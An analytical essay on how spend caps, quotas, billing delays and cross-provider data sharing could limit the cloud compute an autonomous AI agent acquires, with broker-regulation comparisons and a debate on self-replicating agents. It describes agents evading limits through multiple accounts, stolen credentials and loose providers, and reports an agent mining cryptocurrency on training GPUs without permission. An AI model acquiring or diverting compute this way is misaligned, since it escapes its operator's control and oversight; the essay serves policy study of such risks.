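The SEC requires a broker to keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The only exception lets it assign particular checks to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out. A hedge fund that wants its algorithm to trade more has to ask the broker for a higher limit, whereas an AWS customer can remove a spend limit at any time.

The broker's control protects the broker from a customer who wants to take too much risk, while a cloud spend cap protects the customer from an unexpected bill, so it makes sense for the customer to control the cap. AWS's quotas are closer to the broker's limits because AWS decides whether to raise them. But AWS approves smaller increases automatically and doesn't publish how it decides, while the SEC expects brokers to investigate a customer's business and finances and document the decision.

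The legal requirement also applies to every broker with direct access to US securities markets, so a customer can't move to one that performs no checks. The SEC gave this as one of its reasons for a uniform rule. By contrast, an AI agent or its operator can choose among cloud providers with very different limits. Brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still covered the Market Access Rule, as Rule 15c3-5 is commonly known, more than a decade after the Knight case.

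The value of a certification depends on the review behind it. Five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. A similar requirement for cloud providers would probably lead more of them to offer a cap, but regulators would still have to test whether the cap stopped a fast-spending account.

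### Adding up the total

A broker that sends a customer's orders to five exchanges must limit the customer's total across all five. The operator of an AI agent could do the same with cloud spending. With $1,000 a month for five providers, the operator could cap each at $200 and refuse to raise one cap even when the others were unused. The agent would sometimes run out at one provider with $800 left at the others, but its total spending would stay within $1,000, apart from any overshoot.

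This works only for accounts the operator knows about. Brokers also see only the accounts they hold, so an algorithm with a $1 million limit at each of three brokers could have $3 million of exposure without any broker seeing the total. A clearing firm can see more, because a customer may use several executing firms and send all the trades to one clearing firm. If the customer uses several clearing firms, each sees only the trades it clears.

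The nearest equivalent for AI agents may be a payment company such as Stripe. It handles an agent's purchases from many providers, so it could in principle enforce a single limit across all of them. But its default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, which is like giving a trader the full $1 million at every exchange. Stripe also wouldn't see purchases an agent made without it.

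Limits on individual orders are even easier to avoid. In May 2018, according to the PRA, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy about 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff split it into two smaller orders. The exchange accepted the first, for 2 million shares, but the matching sale never went through, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The staff split the order because that was the obvious way to complete a customer's trade, not because they wanted to defeat a safety control. An AI agent that reached the limit on one account might open a second for equally ordinary reasons.

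### Why compute has no margin call

Margin covers a loss that nobody can know in advance. The shares the customer bought for $60,000 might be worth $80,000 or $24,000 next month, so the broker recalculates the customer's stake as the price changes. A cloud customer's debt depends only on the price charged and the amount used. If the market price of H100s halves after an agent rents one, the agent owes no more for the hours it has used.

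A cloud provider could still ask for collateral, and it would be easier to calculate than margin. The deposit needs to cover the most the customer could use before the next payment. For one machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour, that is about $39,600 if the provider charges every 30 days and about $1,320 if it charges daily. The deposit is proportional to the time between charges, and prepaid credit removes the need for one.

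A cloud provider that holds no deposit has more trouble recovering what a customer owes than a broker does. The broker can sell the customer's shares and usually recover most of the loan, while the provider can switch off the machines but can't take back the computing time already used.

### How success raises the limit

A profitable trading algorithm can take larger positions at the same margin rate. If the broker lends half the price of the shares, a customer with $30,000 can hold a $60,000 position. A $10,000 profit lets the customer hold another $20,000 of shares, if the broker's credit limit allows it. An algorithm that keeps making money can therefore increase its positions quickly, like a self-sustaining agent that spends its profits on more machines.

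Losses reduce the position a trading algorithm can hold. If an algorithm with $30,000 loses $10,000, the remaining $20,000 supports a position of only $40,000, and the broker may force it to sell. Cloud usage tiers, by contrast, mostly only rise. An agent that wastes $500 of its operator's money on OpenAI's models still qualifies for the company's top tier.

Spending is a reasonable basis for raising a customer's cloud limit if the provider mainly wants to know whether the customer pays, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent is working properly. Margin is a better test of performance but still an imperfect one, because a trading algorithm can be profitable for months and then lose everything in an hour.

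An agent that pays for compute from its own wallet is closer to the trader. If it loses money, it can afford less compute the next day without anyone lowering its limit. But this happens because its balance is smaller, so a sponsor can reverse it by adding money.

### Whose money is at stake

A cloud provider also loses money when a customer doesn't pay, though usually less than the amount billed. Suppose a customer disappears owing $36,000, and electricity and other usage-dependent costs make up a fifth of the price. If the machines would otherwise have been idle, the provider loses $7,200. If it turned away another customer who would have paid full price, it loses $36,000 of income. Providers therefore have a stronger reason to limit customers who might not pay during a shortage than when they have spare machines.

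If a clearing firm's customer owes $200,000 on futures and can't pay, the firm has to send the clearing house $200,000 in cash, and forgiving part of the customer's debt doesn't reduce that amount. AWS, by contrast, could accept $1,894 for a $6,531 bill partly because most of the difference was probably income it would never receive, not money it had to pay someone else. A large enough default can also make a clearing firm insolvent and spread losses to others, which is one reason the CFTC regulates these limits. Even a very large unpaid cloud bill is unlikely to do that to Amazon or Google.

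The difference is greatest for customers who always pay. A broker earns more when a customer trades more, but larger positions increase what the broker could lose if the market moves against the customer, so it has reason to limit even a customer who has never missed a payment. A cloud provider faces little risk from an operator whose payments have always gone through, and it earns more from every extra hour of compute the operator's agent uses.

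## Whether the limits add up to a ceiling

Any ceiling on the compute an AI agent can acquire must come from the quotas, spend caps and funds on each account, and from the number of accounts the agent can use.

### The bound for one account

Suppose an account can run *Q* machines at once, each costing *p* dollars an hour. The owner sets a spend cap of *S* dollars for a period of *T* hours, and the provider enforces it after a billing delay of *L* hours. The funds and credit available come to *F* dollars. The account can then use at most the smallest of these numbers of machine-hours:

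- *Q* × *T*, which the quota allows
- *S*/*p* + *Q* × *L*, which the spend cap allows, including overshoot
- *F*/*p*, which the money can pay for

Suppose an account has ample funds, a quota of one machine at $50 an hour, a $1,000 cap and a 24-hour billing delay. The machine reaches the $1,000 cap after 20 hours but runs for another 24 before the provider stops it, which makes 44 machine-hours and a bill of $2,200. Without the cap, the quota would let the machine run for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, for $36,000.

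In this example, the delay matters more than the size of the cap. Halving the cap to $500 leaves the agent 34 machine-hours, while cutting the delay to ten minutes leaves it just over 20. With the original cap and delay, raising the quota to ten machines lets the agent use 260 machine-hours and run up a bill of $13,000. An owner who asks for a larger quota therefore weakens the cap, unless the provider enforces it quickly.

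The money is hardest to measure on a postpaid account, where *F* includes whatever the provider lends before it tries to collect.

This assumes that the limits stay fixed. If the account has no cap and its quota starts at one machine and doubles every month, the agent could use 45,360 machine-hours over six 30-day months, compared with 4,320 if the quota stayed at one machine.

### Adding up the accounts

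Ten accounts like the one in the example allow 440 machine-hours with caps and 7,200 without. In general, the total is at most the sum of the separate bounds, whether the accounts are with one provider or ten:

total ≤ Σ min(*Q*ᵢ × *T*, *S*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ + *Q*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ, *F*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Here *i* stands for each account in turn. The sum counts the agent's own money only once, because an agent with $5,000 can't buy more with it by opening nine more accounts. Credit can add up across accounts, since each provider that bills monthly may lend to the agent without knowing that nine others are doing the same. Prepayment therefore limits an agent with many accounts much better than postpaid billing does.

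The formula gives a fixed ceiling only if the number of accounts is fixed too, and no provider controls that number across the market.

### What 7,200 machine-hours can do

If each machine has eight H100s, 7,200 machine-hours provide 57,600 GPU-hours. That is more than enough to run a large model but far too little to train one from scratch.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 GB. A machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it can hold the model with 140 GB left for running it. Without caps, the ten accounts could keep ten copies running all month, but caps would stop each copy in less than two days.

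Training a leading model takes far more compute than the 57,600 GPU-hours. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, those hours amount to about 8 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 6,000 times as many.

The gap is somewhat smaller when measured in GPU-hours, because Epoch AI's figures imply an efficiency above 40%. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 4,300 times the agent's total, and cost $490 million. It warns that its estimates rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague, but even if the estimate of GPU-hours were three times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken more than a thousand times the agent's total.

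The agent's machines would also be scattered, which would make it hard to train a large AI system on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that such training, with current technology, requires chips that are physically close together. Ten machines at ten companies can run ten copies of a model, but they can't easily work as one large computer.

An agent may not need much compute to cause concern. Even one uncapped account is enough for it to keep itself running or make a few copies. Training a successor to the leading models would take far more compute than account limits allow, and would cost far more than the agent could pay.

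### Which limit binds, and who could lift it

The table applies the bound to the four ways an agent can stand to an account.

| Whose account | Binding limit | Who could lift it | Example at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | Spend cap if one covers the service, otherwise the quota | Operator, or an agent with the right permissions; the provider decides on quotas | 44 hours with the $1,000 cap, 720 without |
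| A victim's | Quota, for as long as the theft goes unnoticed | Provider, or a thief with enough of the victim's rights to request more | 24 hours for each day and machine |
| A new one | Starting quota for GPU machines; the balance or card limit for most other services | Provider for the quota; card issuer or a funder for the money | None while the GPU quota is zero |
| One paid from the agent's own funds | The funds | Customers, sponsors or anyone else who sends money | 100 hours with $5,000 |

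For stolen credentials, *T* is the time until someone stops the theft. A victim who checks the account every day therefore limits the thief more than one who checks only the monthly bill, even if both have the same quota.

For new accounts, the binding limit depends on which provider the agent uses. A GPU quota of zero at AWS doesn't stop it from renting GPUs elsewhere. At a rental firm that sells prepaid credit and allows spending of $80 an hour, the agent can run one $50-an-hour machine immediately, for as long as its money lasts. An agent that can compare sellers will choose the one with the loosest limits, so strict limits mostly protect the provider that sets them from losses.

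Except for victims of theft, most people who could lift these limits have a reason to do so, because they want the agent's work or earn money from its spending.

### Whether the layers are independent

Several weak limits can make a strong one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose an account has a spend cap, a quota and a prepaid balance, and each fails to restrain an agent one time in ten. All three fail together one time in 1,000 if the failures are independent, but they could fail together as often as one time in ten if a single mistake can defeat them all.

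Giving the agent the owner's credentials is a mistake because it lets the agent raise the spend cap, buy more credit and request a larger quota, which the provider may grant automatically. The operator may then believe that three limits apply to the agent when only one does.

A good payment history loosens several limits without anyone making a mistake. It can move a customer to a higher usage tier, help them get a larger quota, qualify a business for monthly invoices and make a fraud hold less likely. High spending in one month can also raise the lowest spend limit AWS will accept in the next. If an agent spends heavily for three months and the account's owner pays promptly, the account could therefore have a larger quota by the fourth month, and the owner could no longer be able to set a low cap.

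Some limits are more independent. A card issuer doesn't raise a card's limit because AWS raised a GPU quota, and a shortage of machines affects good and bad customers alike. An operator can also divide control of the limits. One employee could hold the billing login while another controls the policy on which machines the agent may start, and the agent's key could allow it to do neither. The agent would then have to persuade or deceive two people instead of using one password. But if the operator wants the agent to have more compute, both employees will probably follow instructions to provide it.

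### The case for a ceiling

The cloud market could support a much firmer limit than account settings do. Heim's group proposed that governments use cloud providers to oversee the most powerful AI systems, as they already use banks to detect money laundering. Relatively few companies have enough chips to train such systems, and those companies already measure what each customer uses and can disconnect a customer who breaks the rules.

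Metering is the most useful of these for limiting agents. To bill a customer, a provider has to know which hardware the customer rented and for how long. It can multiply the hardware's maximum speed by the rental time to get an upper bound on the customer's computing, without looking at the customer's code. A customer can give a false name, but Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find the billing records very difficult or impossible to falsify.

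Providers can also enforce the limits they set, since they already cut off accounts routinely. Cutting off a particular AI model is harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to know which model was running. If an agent had copies in five accounts, a provider that found one couldn't be sure of finding the other four.

Recognising an agent by its pattern of use would be harder still. Researchers have trained software to tell AI workloads apart by how they use the hardware, with about 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Among 10,000 customers, it could mean 500 wrong results. The tests also distinguished between types of AI workload, which wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had rented the machine.

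The proposal also addresses a much larger scale than a single agent. Its example is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their maximum speed to reach it. At $50 an hour for each eight-GPU machine, the 7,500 machines required would cost $810 million.

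A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work among providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be very difficult for a next-generation model. If the threshold is slightly above what current models need, and the next generation needs ten times as much, the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and hide the work from all of them. This is a good argument for a ceiling on training runs, but it hardly applies to an agent that wants ten machines, because the agent could get them from one or more providers without the purchase seeming unusual.

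### The case against

No company or public body adds up what an agent buys from different providers. Each limit covers at most one seller's accounts, and many limits rise as the customer pays. Even if every large provider adopted strict limits, the agent could buy from smaller providers.

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, part of a debate on an AI forum, Segerie (2024) warned that AI agents able to copy themselves and adapt might become impossible to get rid of. He thought a lot depended on whether they could earn more than their GPUs cost, though he expected the number of copies to level off eventually.

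A critic replied in the comments that such agents would have to operate on the fringes of society, with far less compute than the leading AI companies, and that they would be easier to detect the more work they did. The critic thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, disagreed about how easy it would be to stop agents from acquiring compute. He pointed out that agents with money could rent GPUs from many places with minimal identity checks. They could also pay people to buy gaming GPUs in shops, or recruit people to set up fake AI start-ups. If the large data centres turned them away, they could put machines in ordinary offices. Stopping this would take an enormous effort, and a country that wanted the business could adopt looser rules.

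But Wijk also thought the world could shut such agents out of most of the GPU supply. He didn't claim that they could get even 5% of it, and he expected their position to worsen as countries handled newer chips more carefully. He and the critic agreed that society could limit the agents' scale but disagreed about whether it could reduce the agents' compute to almost nothing.

An agent shut out of most of the world's GPU supply could still find a lot to rent. If the world had ten million GPUs as powerful as the H100, 1% would be 100,000, more than the 60,000 needed to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 90 days. But renting all 100,000 at $2.74 an hour each would cost $274,000 an hour, and in the tests so far, most agents have earned almost nothing. For now, an agent without a sponsor would probably run out of money long before it had rented all the GPUs available to it.

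Another participant estimated that an agent running on a very large model, with 5 TB of parameters, would need only 8 to 12 machines with eight H100s each, which would cost $400 to $600 an hour at $50 a machine. The same person argued that to prevent an agent from renting them, governments would have to control the rental of quite ordinary AI machines. Someone else said they had rented three the week before without any identity check. So at least one seller allowed it, though one person's experience doesn't show how common this was.

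Another commenter suggested that human-run companies might do more than regulation to limit independent agents. If firms ran their own agents for profit, they would lower the price of AI services and raise the cost of compute until little profit remained. An independent agent that also had to hide from the authorities would struggle to compete. This would limit agents that support themselves, but the firms' own agents could still grow as long as the firms paid for them.

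Purchase limits also don't apply to compute the operator already has, so only the operator's own monitoring could limit how much of it an agent diverts. *Let It Flow* (2025), a first-hand account of training Alibaba's ROME model, reports that the agent mined cryptocurrency without permission on GPUs set aside for training. If an agent diverted a tenth of the time on an operator's 100 H100s, it would get 7,200 GPU-hours a month without opening an account or buying anything.

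### Hard caps by default

One remedy is for every provider to put a hard spend cap on each new account by default. If all ten accounts in the earlier example had the $1,000 cap and nobody removed it, the total would fall from 7,200 machine-hours to 440. With a ten-minute delay, it would fall to about 202.

A default cap intrudes little on privacy, because the provider needs only the billing data it already has. The main harm is to ordinary customers whose services stop when they reach the cap. A provider that introduced default caps alone would therefore risk losing customers to a rival, which could advertise that it never cuts anyone off. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, at least among the companies it covers. Small rental firms that don't use prepaid credit might find the rule expensive if they had to build faster billing systems.

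Default caps would limit each account separately, so an agent could still get more compute by using more accounts. With 100 capped accounts and a 24-hour delay, it could use 4,400 machine-hours, and an agent deliberately collecting compute would respond to each cap by opening another account.

### Sharing totals between providers

The other remedy is for providers to report each customer's usage to a neutral body, which would add up the figures and tell the providers when a customer passed a threshold. If an operator ran one uncapped machine at each of ten providers, each provider would see only $36,000 a month in spending, but the neutral body would see the full $360,000.

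According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. They suggest that providers could also share information in a privacy-preserving way to catch customers who split a large training run across providers. For example, a neutral body could tell a provider only that a customer had passed a compute threshold, without revealing where else the customer bought compute or how much.

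Billing delay is as much of a problem for a shared limit as for a single account's cap, so providers would have to share usage totals quickly. If they reported once a month, an operator with ten machines could use 7,200 machine-hours before anyone saw the total. With daily reports, the operator could use 240.

The neutral body would also have to connect accounts to the right person. If ten people each opened an account for the same agent, it would see ten unrelated customers. Stronger identity checks would help, but *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions websites that already claimed to use AI to produce convincing photos of fake identity documents. If the agent used stolen keys, its usage would count towards the victim's total.

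The effect on privacy depends mostly on how much compute a customer must use before being monitored. Heim and colleagues want to monitor only customers that use enough to develop the most advanced AI, nearly all of them large companies. This would raise fewer legal problems than monitoring individuals, because privacy laws generally protect companies less. But an agent that ran one eight-GPU machine for a month would use less than one twenty-thousandth of the GPU-hours needed to reach 10²⁶ operations. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories, and some individuals, so far more people would be monitored than Heim and colleagues intended.

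Sharing between countries would be harder. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the US, and foreign customers might leave American providers that reported on them. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. They also discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, but warn that this could harm the American chip industry.

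Sharing the data also raises a competition problem, because the companies are rivals. A provider that learned how much its customers spent elsewhere could set prices accordingly or guess which of them was about to train a new model. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such details could conflict with antitrust law. The cost of complying could also drive out smaller sellers and leave only the largest companies, which would make oversight easier but would probably raise prices.

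Today, a company that AWS suspends by mistake can move its work to Google Cloud. If both providers acted on a shared total of each customer's purchases, a single error could cut the company off from both. Companies that use several providers for reliability would also look much like an agent splitting up its purchases.

Finally, adding up a customer's spending across providers doesn't limit it unless someone has the authority to act on the total. Heim and colleagues say the US government would need new powers to require providers to halt a customer's work. Without such a rule, a provider that learned its customer was spending $360,000 a month across the market might offer a discount to win the rest of the business.
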